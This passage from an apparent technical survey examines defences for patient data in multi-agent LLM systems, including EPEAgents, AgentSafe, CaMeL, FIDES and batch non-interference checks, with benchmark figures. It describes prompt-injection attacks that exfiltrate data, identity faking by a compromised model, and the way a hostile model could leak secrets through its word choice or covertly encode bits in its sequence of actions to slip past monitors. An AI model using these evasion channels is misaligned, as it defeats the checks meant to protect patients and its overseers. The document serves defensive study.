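Revoking a key can stop an attacker from reading more records, but it cannot undo the exposure of those already read. Keys that expire daily would shorten the period in which new records are at risk. The server should also release encrypted records one at a time, because an attacker cannot use the key on a record that has not left the server. A model that processes records for 40 patients a day does not need to download 4,000.

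### Filtering by task and by security level

Roles can be too coarse when a model needs different data for each task. *Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents EPEAgents, which uses a language model on a trusted server to filter the user's data. Every other model sends the server a description of its job. The filter then forwards only the matching parts of the user's profile, and it also filters the models' intermediate answers. If it is unclear whether a task needs a detail, such as a home address for delivering medicine, a trusted third party can ask the user.

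In the tests, three models worked with 25 invented user profiles. The privacy score was the share of questions about off-limits data that the models declined to answer. With OpenAI's o1 in every role, the filter raised the score on medical multiple-choice questions from 14.6% to 95.4%, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.9%. With Gemini-1.5 in every role, the privacy score reached only 56.5%. The filtering model's ability mattered most. When Gemini-1.5 filtered and o1 did everything else, the score was 58.7%, compared with 97.6% when o1 did both.

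These figures describe models that cooperate. The prompts told the models to refuse questions about data they were not allowed to use, but a hostile model could refuse to answer and still keep the data. It could also give a false job description, such as a tampered billing model describing itself as a doctor. The clinic should assign the roles itself and filter structured records with a fixed list of permissions. It would then need a language model only for free text such as the nurse's notes.

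*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts data by security level. Each model has a permission level and stores information in separate compartments, one for each level and another for suspected junk. A language model and a text-similarity measure check senders' identities and screen messages. The tests used six ordinary models and one attacker. The table shows the share of attacks that failed.

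| Attack | With AgentSafe, turn 5 | With AgentSafe, turn 50 | Without it, turn 5 | Without it, turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using connections between models to obtain data | 81% | 55% | 34% | 28% |
| Faking an identity | 77% | 46% | 31% | 23% |

AgentSafe helps considerably, but a persistent attacker would probably still get through. If each attempt independently fails 81% of the time, an attacker who tries ten times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

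One of its rules also restricts messages in the wrong direction for keeping secrets. A model may send messages only to models at its own level or below. If the pharmacy model has level 3 and the billing model level 1, the pharmacy model may write to the billing model but not the other way round. This prevents a low-level model from feeding false data to a high-level one, but it still allows the pharmacy model to leak a prescription to the billing model. Mao and colleagues also state the right goal, that only models with a sufficient level should have access to a piece of information. To achieve it, the system has to compare the information's level with the recipient's before delivering each message.

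### Keeping data for less time

A model cannot leak data that it no longer has. If the triage model handles 40 patients a day in one continuous conversation, an attacker who takes it over at closing time can read all 40 patients' data. If the model starts a new session for each patient, the attacker can read at most the last patient's data. Liu and colleagues recommend such short-lived sessions. One system they cite, PagedAttention, gives each request its own blocks of cache memory. But engineers use it mainly to save memory, and requests can share blocks until one of them changes the contents. PagedAttention therefore helps organise deletion but is not a security barrier on its own.

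Yuan and colleagues explain that if a model starts afresh during a conversation, it must reread all the earlier dialogue to rebuild its cache, which takes longer as the conversation grows. For the clinic, the natural compromise is to keep the cache during one patient's visit and delete it afterwards.

The clinic also needs to delete the notes that the models store for later. Liu and colleagues describe a shared memory developed by Rezazadeh and colleagues, in which every entry records which models contributed to it and which may read it. If the entries also recorded which patient's data they came from, the clinic could find and delete every entry derived from Marta's record.

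Li and colleagues let the client decide how much stored conversation the cloud may use. With each request, the client sends a flag that allows or forbids use of the KV cache and a limit on how many entries the cloud may use. This control has almost no effect on speed. Their system took 96 milliseconds per token with it and 97 without it.

The control works only if the cloud provider complies, because the cloud still holds the whole cache. Li and colleagues assume a provider that follows the protocol, and they claim no formal guarantee. A curious provider could read the forbidden entries with the methods described earlier without the client noticing. A numerical limit also cannot select by content. Beyond the first layer, the entry for "ibuprofen" depends on the words before it, so it may carry traces of "sertraline" even if the cloud ignores the entry for "sertraline". To enforce the limit,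 the client would have to keep the cache itself or withhold the key to an encrypted copy.

### Whether a central gateway should read the messages

Liu and colleagues propose sending all messages between models through a gateway in the cloud, which blocks any that break the rules. They mistakenly write that the sender's public key encrypts a message and that the receiver decrypts it with private keys. Only the sender's private key can decrypt a message encrypted with the sender's public key, so the receiver couldn't read it. To send a message to the pharmacy model, the program around the triage model should encrypt it with the pharmacy model's public key. The program should then sign the message with its own private key to prove where it came from.

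This correction exposes a conflict in the design, because the gateway cannot inspect a message that only the pharmacy model can open. For the gateway to inspect it, the sender has to encrypt the message for the gateway, which reads it and encrypts it again for the recipient. Names from the billing model and prescriptions from the pharmacy model then pass through the same machine in readable form. An attacker who takes over the gateway gets both, even though the clinic had kept them apart.

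Liu and colleagues also have cloud language models set and enforce the rules, so instructions planted in a message might influence the model that is supposed to block it. They acknowledge the related danger that a compromised coordinator could mislead all the other models.

A safer gateway would forward sealed messages and check only the sender, the recipient, the size and a label listing the permitted readers. A program that the clinic trusts must assign and sign this label, since a compromised model could label a prescription as public. The gateway can then stop the message from reaching anyone not on the list, although it cannot detect names in the text. If the clinic also wants to inspect the text, the nurse's tablet is a better place to do it because it already has the data.

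### Tracking labels outside the model

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, keep the labels in an ordinary program around the language models. Both are designed to stop the planted instructions described earlier, such as text on a web page instructing the model to send the patient's name to that site.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as web pages, but cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the plan and stores each value together with its sources and permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter checks these labels against a policy every time the plan uses a tool.

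Suppose the nurse asks for a drug warning from a website to be sent, with the patient's details, to her pharmacist. The page contains a planted instruction to send the details elsewhere. Only the quarantined model reads the page, so the instruction cannot add a step to the plan. The attacker could still change data that the plan uses, for example by replacing the pharmacist's address if the plan takes it from the same page. The plan would then run as written, but the interpreter would block the message because the new address is not among the permitted readers of Marta's data.

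Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. They also note that the second model adds delay, which could exceed ten seconds for a request involving ten emails. CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, so it offers no protection if someone tricks the nurse into pasting a malicious prompt. It also does not check the final answer for instructions copied from a document, which a person might then follow.

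FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, lets its main model choose each step as it goes. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES can store the data in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. This would solve the triage model's earlier problem by letting it forward the drug list without seeing it.

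Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules. One allows actions with consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. The other allows a message only if all its recipients may read everything in it. The table shows results with GPT-4o. The attack column counts planted instructions that succeeded, and the other columns give the share of tasks completed without an attack.

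| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The rules stopped every attack, with or without the variables. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with rules, but Costa and colleagues inspected these by hand and found no real breach. The variables recover some of the usefulness lost to the rules. On average, FIDES with rules completed about half the tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with rules and 84% without them.

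The paper's introduction says the variables alone reduce task completion by only 6.3% when the rules are off, but the detailed results show a drop of 23.7 percentage points. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o handling variables poorly. With the stronger o1 model and the rules on, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Newer models may do better still. Other failures were by design, such as when a task required the agent to follow instructions from an untrusted file.

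The zero in the attack column depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real clinic could not know in advance which fields attackers would use. The clinic would have to treat every web page, email and uploaded document as untrusted, so it would probably complete fewer tasks.

Both systems can still leak data indirectly. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that, for a fixed sequence of actions, changing the secret data does not change what the sequence writes to public places. The property does not cover what an observer can learn from the choice of actions. If the agent books a follow-up appointment only for patients on sertraline, anyone who can see the calendar learns who takes it, even though the entry never mentions the drug. Tallam and Miller give a similar example for CaMeL,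 in which a program contacts a website n times, where n is a secret number, so the site's access log reveals n.

### Keeping users in the same batch apart

Labels can also show whether a model mixes different customers' data, as in the batch attack by Küchler and colleagues described earlier. When they modified the most suitable layer, the model repeated another user's question for 88% to 100% of test prompts.

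Their defence checks the model's sequence of operations before anyone uses it. It gives each user in the batch a number and tracks which users' data could have influenced each value. Storing the full set of users for every value would take too much memory, so the checker stores only the lowest and highest numbers. When an operation combines values labelled (a, b) and (c, d), the result gets the label

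(min(a, c), max(b, d)).

| Operation | Labels going in | Label coming out |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply user 2's activation by the weights | (2, 2) and a neutral label | (2, 2) |
| Combine two words of user 2's prompt | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Scale all values by the largest in the batch | (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) | (1, 3) |

If the two numbers differ, more than one user may have influenced the value. A model passes if every output carries only the number of the user who receives it. Passing proves non-interference, meaning no user's input can affect another user's output. Non-interference is stronger than explicit secrecy because it also covers influence through the choice of operations.

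Küchler and colleagues applied the check to 1,680 model files. It proved 361 free of such leaks and found leaks in 269, all caused by the rounding method mentioned earlier. It gave no result for the other 1,050, because a file could drop out at several stages, for instance if the checker had no rule for one of the file's operations. No file took more than 30 minutes.

Each proof covers only the input sizes that the checker examined. A hidden leak could activate at a different size, so the service has to check every size it uses. The method also requires models to be in the ONNX format, and it assumes that the software that assembles batches and returns answers is sound. A clinic whose model has not passed can ask the provider to process its requests alone, which avoids the problem but uses the hardware less efficiently.

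### What still holds if the model is hostile

Some of the protections do not depend on the model following the rules, so they still work if an attacker controls everything the model writes but not the machine it runs on or the programs that enforce the rules. They are weaker if the attacker also controls the machine, which can use its own network connection to send out anything it receives.

| Protection | Hostile model on an honest host | Hostile model and host |
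|---|---|---|
| Withholding data from the model | Holds | Holds |
| Encrypting records for attributes the model lacks | Holds | Holds |
| Checking permitted readers before each message | Blocks direct disclosure, but not indirect signals | Fails for all data the host received |
| Checking the architecture for leaks within a batch | Holds for the checked file and sizes | Fails |
| Telling the model to refuse or to ignore data | Fails | Fails |

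The third row goes beyond what Costa and colleagues tested, because they assume the models are trustworthy. But FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything the model has read, whatever the output contains. A name hidden in the choice of words, as in *TrojanStego*, therefore carries the same restrictions as a name written out. The protection ends when a permitted reader, such as the nurse, copies the text to a place where no program tracks labels.

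The rule about untrusted text does not stop a hostile model. FIDES trusts the decisions of a model that has read only trusted data, so a hostile model could still order the wrong drug. Costa and colleagues discuss using this rule without the check on readers, reasoning that a disclosure is probably intentional if untrusted text did not influence it. With a hostile model, the attacker may have intended the disclosure, so the clinic should always check the readers as well.

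A hostile model can also send signals through its choice of permitted actions. If it chooses among eight actions at each of ten steps, and an outsider can observe the choices, it can transmit 30 bits. That is enough to identify one of 200 patients and one of several thousand drugs without putting a forbidden word in any message.

The clinic can close much of this channel by setting the steps before any model reads the patient's data. Its program could contact the triage, pharmacy and billing models once each per visit, in the same order and at set times, with messages of a standard length. This works only for tasks whose correct steps do not depend on the data. Costa and colleagues classify 56% of the banking tasks in AgentDojo and 95% of the office tasks this way. For other tasks, a person can approve each step that depends on private data, or the clinic can accept a small leak and limit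 how many choices the model gets.
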